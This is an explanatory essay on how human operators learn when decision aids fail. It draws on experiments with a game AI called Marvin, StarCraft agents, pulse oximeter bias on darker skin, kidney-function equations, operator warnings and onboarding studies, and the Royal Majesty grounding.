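An aid's *error boundary* separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function f that takes an input x and the aid's output h(x) and returns "true" if the output is correct. The aid's decision boundary instead separates cases by the label the aid gives them, such as high-risk and low-risk patients. The operator has her own mental version of the error boundary, based only on what she can observe. She raises false alarms if she expects the aid to be wrong in too many cases, and her hit rate falls if she expects it in too few.

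One experiment used a computer game set on an assembly line to test how well people learn when an AI fails. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the player either accepted its answer or pressed a "compute" button that always gave the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin had a better than 80% chance of being right. The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could make money only by working out when Marvin failed. They saw the result after every choice.

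The experimenters hired 25 online workers for each condition and varied the rule behind Marvin's errors. Under a simple rule, Marvin failed on objects with a particular pair of features, such as red squares. Under a compound rule, it failed on both red squares and small circles. Workers earned less under the compound rule, and their earnings generally fell as the number of visible features increased.

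Marvin, the decision aid, failed on all small circles, and one worker needed about 45 objects to learn to override it on small circles of any colour. She lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on those. She then made mistakes on small blue circles, learned to override Marvin on those too, and later made another mistake on a red one. The rule had just two conditions, the objects had three visible features, and she was shown the correct answer every time.

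The experimenters also made the rule less reliable. The settings below give Marvin's chance of error on objects inside and outside the rule.

| Error rate inside the rule | Error rate outside it | What workers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | The share choosing correctly rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | It rose over time, with more difficulty |
| 70% | 0% | It rose over time, but on many objects that Marvin got right, fewer than half trusted it |
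| 85% | 15% | It stayed near 50% throughout |

The last row is the worrying one, because real aids make errors both inside and outside any failure regime. The invented aid in the previous section was wrong in 60% of cases inside its regime and 8% outside it.

The payoffs may explain part of that result. With a 15% error rate outside the rule, accepting Marvin's answer on an ordinary object earned 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other settings, so workers lost little if they stopped relying on Marvin. But the experimenters dropped the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes the learning look better than it was. Few others seem to have tested the question, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

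These workers had to discover the boundary themselves, whereas a physician can hear about asthma from a colleague. A study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came closer to the physician's situation. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) paired AI agents with people who had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. The players had to defend a base against waves of enemies and could hand some of their soldiers to an agent. The researchers rigged the agents to fail under stated conditions, which arose in about a third of the waves. One agent stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

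Everything in that condition is visible on the screen, but hardly anyone would think to count marines. The researchers found no evidence that practice alone improved players' understanding of the agents or their scores. Players improved on both after seeing explanations of which facts had driven each of an agent's actions. They made better choices about when to use the agent, and some positioned their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left, which prevented the failure. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

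Some players understood correct explanations but rejected them because no human would fail that way. Others saw a few failures and declared the AI "terrible". A failure regime should be easier to accept and remember if it has an understandable cause. The asthma error has such a cause, but nothing explains why an odd number of marines should matter.

People also learn little from experience if they never find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer hard reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that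 feedback, the unhelpful one persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Five conversations is not many, and a physician can check advice against her own expertise. But she may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home, which leaves her without feedback, as those participants were.

### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

Clinicians who recognise a failure regime often have no equivalent of the button that always gave Marvin's players the right answer. Two familiar measurements illustrate this.

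A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how much light the pulsing blood absorbs. Hospitals attach rules to the readings, such as giving oxygen below a certain figure, and early warning scores use them as an input, though the device itself recommends nothing. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device can read too high in patients with darker skin. Rules and scores that rely on those readings will then make the patients look safer than they are.

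*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with nearly simultaneous tests of arterial blood from hospital patients on oxygen. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which most clinicians would find acceptable, the true saturation was dangerously low (below 88%) in 88 of 749 tests on Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 tests on White patients (3.6%).

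A clinician can see a patient's skin before making any decision, but skin tone is only a loose cue to the failure regime. The study sorted patients by recorded race, which is a rough guide to skin tone, and in 88% of the tests on Black patients the saturation was not dangerously low. White patients had hidden low oxygen too, so in the terms of Bansal and colleagues' game, the errors fall on both sides of the line.

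An operator reading a pulse oximeter also cannot tell how large the error is in a particular patient. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Pulse Oximeter Accuracy and Limitations* (2021) explains that a reading of 90% generally means a true saturation between 86% and 94%. Skin pigment, poor circulation, cold fingers and nail polish all affect the reading. Subtracting a fixed amount from the readings of every patient with dark skin would raise many false alarms and still miss the largest errors.

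In a hospital, she can have a laboratory analyser measure the saturation of an arterial blood sample within minutes. Taking the sample hurts, and the result shows the saturation at only one moment, so she won't want to test everybody. Suppose that missing a dangerously low saturation is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test. Then, as in the previous section, she should test anyone with more than a 4.8% chance of having a saturation that low. On Sjoding and colleagues' figures, that means testing Black patients with readings of 92% to 96% but not White patients with the same readings. In 1,000 such tests, she would find about 117 patients with dangerously low saturation and hurt the other 883 unnecessarily. If a miss were 30 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold would fall to 3.2% and she should test both groups.

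Now suppose a patient at home tells a nurse by telephone that his oximeter shows the same reading, 93%. She knows he has dark skin and knows about the problem, so her hit rate is perfect. But she can't test his blood, and even a clinician in the room would find it harder to see blue lips on darker skin. Her accuracy inside the regime, u1, is therefore no better than the aid's, a1, and the first term of the gain formula is zero however well she recognises the regime. Any false alarms lower the gain.

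She can still tell the patient to come in so that someone can estimate his oxygen better than she can. Whether the journey is worthwhile depends on how likely he is to be in danger, and the 11.7% may not apply to him, because it comes from patients ill enough to have had arterial blood drawn. The FDA's advice to watch trends instead of relying on absolute cut-offs helps a little. If the device over-reads by a similar amount each day, a fall from 97% to 93% still suggests that his oxygen has dropped, even if neither reading is right.

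### Kidney estimates and unusual muscle

Doctors need to know how fast a patient's kidneys filter the blood, because many drugs leave the body that way and build up if the dose is too high. Measuring the rate directly takes hours, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. The less the kidneys filter, the more creatinine stays in the blood. The equation published by Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, is for men

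eGFR = 142 × min(S/0.9, 1)^(−0.302) × max(S/0.9, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age,

where S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and eGFR is the estimated filtration rate in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. Women have slightly different constants. The equation has no term for muscle. In effect, it assumes that the patient has about as much as other people of the same age and sex.

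For a man of 70 with a creatinine of 0.8, the equation estimates a filtration rate of 95, which is healthy. If long illness has wasted his muscles so that he makes only half as much creatinine as other men his age, the estimate is too high. A man with ordinary muscle and the same kidneys would have a creatinine of about 1.6, and the equation would give him 46. A dosing program that uses the 95 could recommend roughly twice as much of a drug as the first man's kidneys can clear.

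Anyone who looks at the patient's arms can see the regime, but a pharmacist who checks prescriptions from another floor can't. As with the oximeter, a doctor can use the cue to judge the likely direction of the error. Too little muscle makes the kidneys look better than they are, and a bodybuilder's bulk makes them look worse. The doctor can't judge the size of the error, because nobody can tell by looking whether the man makes half or three-quarters of the usual creatinine. The answer is 46 if he makes half and 75 if he makes three-quarters, so the doctor knows that 95 is too high but not which dose to give instead.

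Regulators have suggested a partial remedy. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, in *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment* (2019), advises prescribers to use an older formula for several groups, including patients at extremes of muscle mass, which it defines as a body mass index below 18 or above 40. The older formula, known as Cockcroft–Gault, is for men

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × S).

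If the man weighs 50 kg, the alternative formula gives 61 millilitres per minute, though this figure is not adjusted to a standard body size and so isn't strictly comparable with the 95. This is probably an improvement for a thin patient, because his weight partly reflects how much muscle he has. If he weighs 80 kg because fat has replaced the muscle, the formula gives 97, and his body mass index would not have prompted anyone to use it. Both formulas rely on the same creatinine measurement, so they can fail on the same patient, which is another case of the shared-errors problem.

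A better alternative is cystatin C, a protein that cells throughout the body produce and whose level depends much less on muscle. In its 2024 guideline on chronic kidney disease, the international group KDIGO recommends estimates that combine cystatin C with creatinine when creatinine alone is likely to mislead and the result would affect a decision. For the most consequential decisions, it recommends measuring filtration directly with an injected tracer. But many hospitals send cystatin C samples to an outside laboratory, and the result can take days. A doctor adjusting a long-term prescription can wait that long, but one choosing tonight's dose can't. For some drugs, though, she can measure the level in the patient's blood soon afterwards and correct the next dose. Cystatin C also has failure regimes, because inflammation and steroid treatment can change its level independently of kidney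 function, and seriously ill patients often have both.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion in a very different setting. They told people which groups of fake reviews, satellite images and birds an AI did badly on. Whether this helped depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct the answer once they knew it was wrong.

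### Why not build the exception into the aid?

If people can describe a failure regime well enough to tell a physician about it, they can presumably describe it to a programmer. The software could then check every case for the cue, without the lapses of attention and memory that operators have. On this view, leaving that check to operators just means releasing a faulty product.

Cabrera and colleagues reply that developers often can't repair a modern model so neatly. They cite interviews in which practitioners described fixing one problem and then seeing the model fail in unrelated ways, and another study in which practitioners avoided or limited updates because they feared this.

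Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) measured how disruptive retraining can be in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan default or death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better at ranking cases, but it got only 40% to 76% of the first version's correct answers right. A model trained on 200 examples is much cruder than anything a hospital should buy, so ordinary updates may be less disruptive. Adding a penalty during training for each error the first version had not made also reduced the disruption, at first with little loss of performance.

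When an update introduces new errors, what the operator learned about the old version no longer holds. In the same paper, workers played 150 rounds of the Marvin game, and halfway through Marvin improved from 80% to 85% correct. If the improved Marvin also failed on objects it used to get right, workers earned less than those who kept the old version. In the paper's hypothetical example, a doctor has learned over a year to trust a 95% accurate aid on elderly patients, and the hospital then installs a 98% accurate version that makes its errors on the elderly.

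However, this is an argument against retraining, and many exceptions can be handled without it. A programmer can leave the pneumonia model unchanged and add one line of code that withholds its score when the chart lists asthma. The physician still has to decide about the patient, but she no longer has to remember that the model is unreliable for patients with asthma. When the cue is already in the data, and the hospital or the manufacturer can change the software around the model, I see no good reason to rely on the operator's memory.

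The objection is weaker when the cue never enters the data. Most records have no field for the state of a man's arms, or for what he said when asked what he wanted from treatment. A hospital could add a box for a nurse to tick, and the software could then request a cystatin C test automatically. That would be an improvement, because the nurse can look without the pressure of making the decision. But somebody still has to look, and the box has to describe the cause of the error, not just a group in which the error seems more common. The 2009 version of the kidney equation multiplied the estimates of Black patients by 1.159, a practice that people had often defended by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. The multiplier made the kidneys of many Black patients look healthier than they were, regardless of how much muscle they had, and the 2021 equation dropped it.

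Designers might instead accept a less accurate aid whose failures are easier to predict. Bansal and colleagues tried something close to this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, by training models to benefit the person and AI as a team, not just to be accurate. The results were mixed. With a simple model of hospital deaths, the benefit calculated from the model's own probabilities rose by 0.066, but the benefit on actual outcomes fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

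So the objection holds for asthma and for most other regimes that a computer can find in the record. Operators still have to recognise the regime if only a person can observe the cue, if the hospital can't alter a purchased product, or if a fix is still pending. Kidney estimates in patients with muscle wasting meet the first condition, and they are a good candidate for selective override wherever a cystatin C result can arrive before the dose has to be set.

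## Telling and training operators where the aid fails

A doctor who notices that a patient's muscles have wasted will doubt the estimate of his kidney function only if she knows that muscle mass affects it. She might work this out from her own cases, but it is quicker and safer if somebody tells her. Manufacturers give similar warnings when they list an aid's weaknesses in the manual. Several experiments have tested whether people who receive such warnings make better decisions.

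### Air traffic control

In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) ran an early test with air traffic controllers, who used an automated detector to help them spot conflicts between aircraft in simulated traffic. The detector was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group learned that the detector would do worse in those scenarios.

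These controllers trusted the detector less in free flight, as intended, but they performed no better overall than the other group. They reported more of the real conflicts and also more conflicts that did not exist. Psychologists call this a shift in bias, because people can produce it by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, without getting better at telling danger from safety.

Suppose that controllers without the warning report 80 of 100 real conflicts and raise 50 false alarms, while those with it report 90 and raise 100. The warning prevents 10 misses but adds 50 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed conflict is more than five times as bad as a false alarm, as it presumably is for aircraft. But a supervisor could get much the same result by telling everyone to be more cautious, without mentioning the detector.

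Masalonis also found that, despite the warning, the informed controllers reported being more likely overall to accept the detector's judgements without question. This was mostly right, since the detector was usually correct.

A later study by the US Federal Aviation Administration produced a similar result. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, had 16 volunteers with no experience of the job reroute flights around storms. In each scenario, they had four minutes to reroute five flights, with six open routes to choose from for each. Routes scored more points for better weather, less congestion and shorter delays, but looking up these figures took three seconds per route. In most scenarios, a tool recommended either one or three routes per flight. When the tool was reliable, its single recommendation was the best route for four of the five flights. When it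 was unreliable, it always recommended the second- or third-best route.

Half the volunteers saw three extra slides explaining that one version of the tool worked well for eastbound flights and the other for westbound flights. They had the rule on a printed card and knew the version and the direction before each scenario began, so they could recognise the failure regime every time. The other volunteers knew only that the tool's quality varied.

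Volunteers who had seen the slides did not score significantly higher overall (p = 0.089). They did no better than the others when they had few side tasks, but clearly better when they had many (p = 0.010). The two groups scored about the same in the scenarios without recommendations, so the difference probably came from how they used the tool.

The scores showed no significant sign that the slides helped most when the tool was unreliable, which is when an uninformed person would follow bad advice. Woroch and colleagues think the slides saved time, since volunteers who knew that the tool was good in a scenario did not have to examine the alternatives as thoroughly. The volunteers' own ratings fit this explanation. Those who had seen the slides rated the physical work, such as key presses, at 2.8 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for the others. They also said they relied on the tool much more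 when it was reliable, whereas the others relied on it about equally throughout.

At the end, the volunteers who knew about the tool's weakness rated its recommendations at 7.1 out of 10, compared with 5.0 for those who didn't know. These figures are rough because each group had only eight people, and all the volunteers were novices. Woroch and colleagues expect experienced traffic managers to need more persuading, because they already have solutions that have worked for them.

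The slides deliberately contained no percentages, because some people in an earlier laboratory study by Wiegmann had agreed with an aid about as often as it was said to be right. On yes-or-no questions, someone who agrees with an 80% accurate aid in a random 80% of cases will be right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

### Warnings next to the case

Cabrera and colleagues did give percentages, and showed them next to the cases they applied to. They recruited 225 online workers, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. The tasks were to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, to sort satellite images into ten kinds of scene, and to identify ten species of bird. Each worker judged 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and the rest saw the answers plus, on 10 of the 30 items, a warning about how often the AI was right on items of that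 kind or how often it confused two classes.

The researchers scripted the AI's answers. It was right on 19 of the 20 items without warnings, on 2 of the 5 in one weak group and on 1 of the 5 in the other. Its true accuracy was therefore 73%, although the workers were told it was 90%. The software attached warnings to every item in the weak groups and to no others, in effect a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, so the workers did not have to recognise the failure regime themselves.

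| Task | Items with warnings | Overall accuracy with AI and warnings, compared with no AI | Accuracy on the items with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher by 6 to 22 percentage points | No significant difference between conditions |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference between conditions |
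| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher by 0 to 16 percentage points | Woodpeckers: lower with the AI alone than in the other two conditions. Wrens: no significant difference |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. People who received warnings were not significantly more accurate overall in any of the tasks than people who saw the AI without them, so the experiment is weaker evidence for warnings than the two improvements suggest.

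Warnings worked as intended for the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart fairly well on their own, but did worse when they saw the AI's mostly wrong answers. With a warning, they did about as well as people who had no AI. Across the whole bird task, people who received warnings were more accurate on average than either the AI or people working alone.

People working alone were already correct about 90% of the time on the satellite images. They could see for themselves when the AI had confused a cloud with a glacier, so the warning added little.

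The hotel review results are more puzzling. People working alone were right 56% of the time, and those with the AI and warnings did about 14 points better. Almost all of this gain came from the 20 reviews without warnings, where their accuracy was about 20 points higher. They still did worse than the AI alone, which was right 73% of the time, though they could have beaten it without knowing anything about fake reviews. If an AI is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the reviews without warnings and reversed its answer on the rest would have got 19 of the 20 right without warnings and 7 of the 10 right with them, or 87% overall.

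Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A warning to "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than one that gave a percentage. The bird warnings came closer to this because they named the two species that the AI confused, which indicated the likely alternative. But people can reverse an answer only when there are few alternatives, so a doctor who knows that a kidney estimate is wrong can't get the right dose this way.

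Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the more consistent benefit of warnings was greater reliance on the AI where no warning appeared. In the reviews task, people with warnings were about 7 points more accurate on items without a warning than people who saw the AI alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and part of it may come from the study's design, because everyone who saw the AI was told it was 90% accurate and then met many more errors than that implied. People with warnings could attribute most of these errors to particular kinds of item, whereas to people without them the AI may just have seemed worse than promised. Warnings might have made less difference if the stated accuracy had been true.

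Still, these results are some reassurance that a physician who hears about the asthma error won't stop trusting the aid's scores for other patients. In all three experiments, people who knew where the aid was weak seem to have relied on it elsewhere at least as much as people who didn't know. In the gain formula, the warning lowered f, the rate at which people set good advice aside. In the reviews task, people who had seen warnings also rated the AI no less trustworthy or helpful than people who had not.

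### Rules found by an algorithm

Someone has to discover a failure regime before anyone can warn operators about it. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues at MIT first tried having users discover the regimes themselves. In a 2022 study, people saw examples from regions where an AI did much worse or much better than a person, and described each region in their own words. Only half described the regions accurately. Those who did made significantly better decisions afterwards, perhaps because understanding the regions helped them, or because attentive people do well at both tasks.

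A year later, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used an algorithm to find and describe the regions instead. In one task, people had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The algorithm requires data on people's answers without the AI, when they choose to use the AI's answer, the AI's answers and the correct answers. The researchers collected the human data from 25 people.

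The algorithm then converts each photograph into a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar numbers to pictures and texts with similar content. It adds the AI's output to the list, which we can call z, and looks for a region with centre c and radius γ. A photograph lies in the region if

‖w ∘ (z − c)‖ < γ,

where w is a list of weights that stretch or shrink each dimension and ∘ means multiplying the lists item by item. Each region comes with a recommendation, either to use the AI or to ignore it. The algorithm chooses c, γ, w and the recommendation so as to maximise

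gain = errors people make in the region now − errors they would make by following the recommendation.

If people now get 70 of a region's 100 photographs right and would get 85 right by using the AI, the gain is 15. The gain depends on what people already do, so a region where the AI is often wrong adds nothing if people already ignore the AI there. The algorithm adds regions one at a time and rejects any that are too small, too large or bring too little gain. It can also require most of the photographs in a region to call for the same recommendation.

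A language model then describes each region. It receives captions of 15 photographs from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a description that distinguishes the two groups. The algorithm finds the outside photograph that best fits this description and the inside one that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and has the model write a new description. In one example, the region consisted of empty highways at night. The captions mentioned cars only when there were some, so the first description left out that the highways were empty. After the algorithm found a busy city street that resembled the description, the language model added that the highway was uncongested.

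People learned the rules in short lessons. For each region they judged a photograph, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and then saw the description, the recommendation and more examples. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The researchers ran the same experiment with multiple-choice exam questions, using GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, as the AI.

| | Road photographs | Exam questions |
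|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI and advice on each case, without lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the road photographs, the lessons significantly raised accuracy, by 5.4 points. People also spent less time on each photograph (5.9 seconds instead of 7.8) and used the AI's answer more often (on 26% of photographs instead of 17%). As in the air traffic studies, people who knew more about the aid's weaknesses used it more readily.

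Even the people who had no lessons had seen a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph, so the experiment compares telling people where the AI fails with teaching them. People who had only read the card did no better than people without the AI. The card gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none. This may not have helped much, because someone trying to find out whether there is a traffic light can't tell which figure applies. At most, the card would make them more suspicious when the AI reports no light.

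Whether the rules themselves helped is less certain. Another group practised on examples chosen by a different method. They were shown the right answers but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the groups is small compared with the uncertainty in each score, so practice with feedback may explain much of the improvement.

In a separate test, the researchers planted artificial regions in the data and checked whether the algorithm could recover them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.02 for road photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. Simulated decisions that followed its rules still had an error rate of 17.8% on new road photographs, about one percentage point lower than with rival methods.

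Mozannar and colleagues did not establish why advice on each case failed to help. The advice may often have been wrong, as the recovery test suggests. A person who has learned a rule can ignore it when a photograph obviously doesn't fit, but may give in to on-screen advice to use the AI. People who had both lessons and advice used the AI's answer on 67% of photographs, and their accuracy was close to the AI's own. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who had the advice without lessons used the AI's answer on only 21%. The advice also took time to read. People who had it without lessons needed 29.5 seconds per exam question instead of 23.6.

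The lessons could add little on the exam questions. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so there were probably few kinds of question on which people should have overruled it. GPT-3.5 also gave a reason for each answer, and some of these reasons, such as "the answer cannot be provided with the given information", were enough to make a reader suspicious without a rule.

### Learning from results

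People can learn when to rely on an aid without being taught, if they have a clear idea of how accurate it is and how accurate they are. In one experiment, 162 psychology students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and could ask for advice that they knew was right 70% of the time. When they worked alone, they were right on about 95% of the easy displays but did little better than chance on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to ask for advice on every hard display and never on an easy one.

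The students typically asked for advice on only 7 of 240 easy displays. On hard displays, they asked 40% of the time if they had practised hard ones beforehand and 30% of the time if they hadn't. They got 95% of the easy displays right and 61% of the hard ones, or 78% overall. This was better than the advice alone (70%) and their expected score without it (about 74%). Asking on every hard display would have brought them to about 82%, so they achieved about half of the possible improvement over working without advice.

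The advice in this experiment was no worse on easy displays than on hard ones. The students ignored it on the easy ones because the movement was obvious and they could tell they were better than the advice. This skill doesn't carry over to the asthma error or to wasted muscle, because such cases seem ordinary to a doctor who hasn't heard about the problem.

People may learn less from watching a generative AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw a tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Their average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after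 five.

A person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and didn't mind writing the descriptions, would have bid up to 45 cents after one failure and up to 25 cents after five. The actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had noticed the errors, but if they took the ten attempts as a fair sample, the number of errors should have affected their bids much more.

The bids were about the same whether the tool had failed on simple diagrams or complex ones. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple tasks to put people off more, as they would if people reject algorithms because their mistakes look stupid. The result makes it a little less likely that hearing about a stupid-looking error will turn operators against an aid. Anthis and colleagues suggest that how easily people can learn the pattern of errors may matter more, but they did not vary this.

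All of this assumes that people find out which answers were right. As the experiment with the consistently wrong chatbot showed, people who don't find out can go on believing bad advice. At work, an operator's own decision can determine whether she finds out. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan have modelled this problem mathematically, and their business school, ESMT Berlin, illustrates it with a biopsy. If a machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor agrees, the laboratory result shows whether the machine was right. If she overrides it and does no biopsy, she may never know, so her trust in the machine doesn't change and she overrides it again the next time. In the model, a person can therefore keep rejecting good advice without any prejudice against machines.

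Whether operators learn if an override was right depends on its direction. A doctor who does a biopsy the machine advised against soon learns whether she was right. Most of the overrides discussed so far are less informative. A physician who admits every pneumonia patient with asthma sees them recover but can't tell how they would have fared at home, and the people who built the pneumonia models had the same problem. A doctor who halves a drug dose for a man with wasted muscles may likewise never learn whether the full dose would have harmed him.

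### When the aid changes

An operator who always overrides the aid in a known failure regime gets little evidence that someone has repaired it. As the gain formula showed, an update that improves the aid in that regime can turn helpful overrides into harmful ones. If nobody tells her about the update, she will probably keep overriding.

An update can also create a new failure regime, and an operator who has learned to check the aid less wherever there is no warning is then worse off than one who was never taught to. A list of known weaknesses can therefore encourage automation bias in the cases it leaves out. In the hotel review task, the extra reliance was justified because the AI was right on 95% of the reviews without warnings. If it had also been weak on, say, reviews written in the past tense, and nobody had noticed, people who were given warnings might well have accepted more of those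 errors than people who were not.

Cabrera and colleagues proposed issuing new warnings with every new version of a model, but did not test whether people can unlearn the old ones. The makers also cannot learn from operators' experience that a warning is out of date if operators no longer see how the aid's advice would have turned out. A hospital can get round this by recording what the aid recommended each time someone overrode it, and comparing the recommendation with any later measurement that shows whether it was right. For the man with wasted muscles, that measurement could be the cystatin C result that arrives a few days after the doctor has chosen the first dose.

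## Recognising a failure regime while the case is under way

A doctor can know that muscle wasting distorts estimates of kidney function and still prescribe the wrong dose to a thin patient on a busy night. To override the aid in time, she needs a visible cue that the estimate may be wrong. She has to notice the cue, connect it with the known weakness, and decide that it justifies rejecting the recommendation. She also needs a better way to choose the dose in the time available.

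The operator scores a hit only if a cue appears and she notices it, connects it to the failure regime and acts on it. If each of these four steps is 95% reliable, her hit rate is 0.95⁴, or 81%. At 90%, it is 66%. In the earlier example of a regime that covers 5% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, this drop cuts the gain from 65 correct decisions in 10,000 to 41. Having an alternative ready affects u1, her own accuracy inside the regime, rather than her hit rate. If she recognises the failure but runs out of time, she may do no better than the aid.

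### The Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers thought they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) gives an unusually full account of what the crew could have seen and when.

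The autopilot kept the ship on a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates, so it no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship west-south-west at about half a knot.

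Dead reckoning was a known failure regime, and the receiver's screen showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for no valid satellite position. The officers testified that they understood both symbols and had seen them before. The ship sailed on for about 33 hours despite a long series of cues.

| Cue | When | Why it led to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chirps from the GPS receiver, lasting one second in all | About an hour after departure | The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected a louder external alarm |
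| "DR" and "SOL" on the receiver's screen | Continuously | Officers read the coordinates but not the symbols |
| The autopilot's position alarm | It never sounded | It compared two positions calculated from the same speed and heading |
| Positions from Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land | Throughout, with the best accuracy near the US coast | Nobody compared them properly with the GPS positions |
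| A buoy on the radar | About 18:45 | It was probably the wrong buoy, but it appeared where and when the chief officer expected the right one |
| A yellow light, then high red lights | From about 20:30 | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing |
| A fishing boat's radio call to a cruise ship, giving its position | 20:42 | The call conveyed no urgency and came amid talk in Portuguese |
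| No sign of the next buoy | By about 21:45 | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it |
| The depth alarm | During the last hour | It was still at zero, the setting for use in port |
| Blue and white water ahead | Shortly after 22:10 | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |

The NTSB thought it reasonable for the second officer not to answer the radio call, but it did not excuse his response to the lights, the missing buoy or the water.

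### How the crew missed a displayed warning

The officers had to read the ship's position off the GPS receiver every hour and mark it on the chart. If they kept to that schedule, they looked at the screen 33 times while it showed "DR" and "SOL" along with the coordinates, and none of the three officers noticed. The crew saw the symbols immediately after the grounding, when they were looking for a fault instead of coordinates.

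They had little reason to look for anything else. The GPS had worked well for about three years, and the NTSB suggests that they may therefore have come to believe they no longer needed a second source. It cites earlier research showing that people are poor monitors of automated systems. The autopilot manufacturer's manual also warned that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

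The crew had recognised GPS trouble before. When something blocked or disturbed the satellite signals, the position on the map jumped about, "DR" and "SOL" appeared, and the autopilot usually sounded its loud position alarm. The officers had worked out the best order for pressing the buttons. On the last voyage the same symbols appeared without the alarm or the jumping map, and nobody reacted, apparently because the crew had learned to respond to the alarm rather than the symbols.

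In 1980, Wiener and Curry warned of what they called primary/backup inversion, in which people stop consulting the main indicator because a backup alarm has always gone off when it mattered. The NTSB found the same pattern in a 1987 Northwest Airlines crash, in which the pilots tried to take off with the wing flaps and slats in the wrong position. They had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking for themselves.

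Earlier episodes had generally cleared up within a few minutes, which may also have wrongly taught the officers to treat "DR" as a brief nuisance. In February 1995 the cruise line moved the antenna to a place with a clearer view of the satellites, and the crew complained much less about the problem. The move made the GPS more dependable but gave the crew less practice at handling its failures. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, had been in charge of a watch for only three weeks. He had learned the equipment from manuals and from colleagues in routine conditions, and the NTSB thought he had probably seen very few malfunctions.

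Most of the crew's checks relied on the faulty receiver. The hourly marks on the chart and the map on the console both came from the GPS, so they matched when the captain visited the bridge and compared them. The autopilot compared the receiver's dead reckoning with its own, and would sound an alarm only if they differed by more than 200 metres. Both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they developed the same error. More checks of this kind would not have helped, because they would have shared the same errors.

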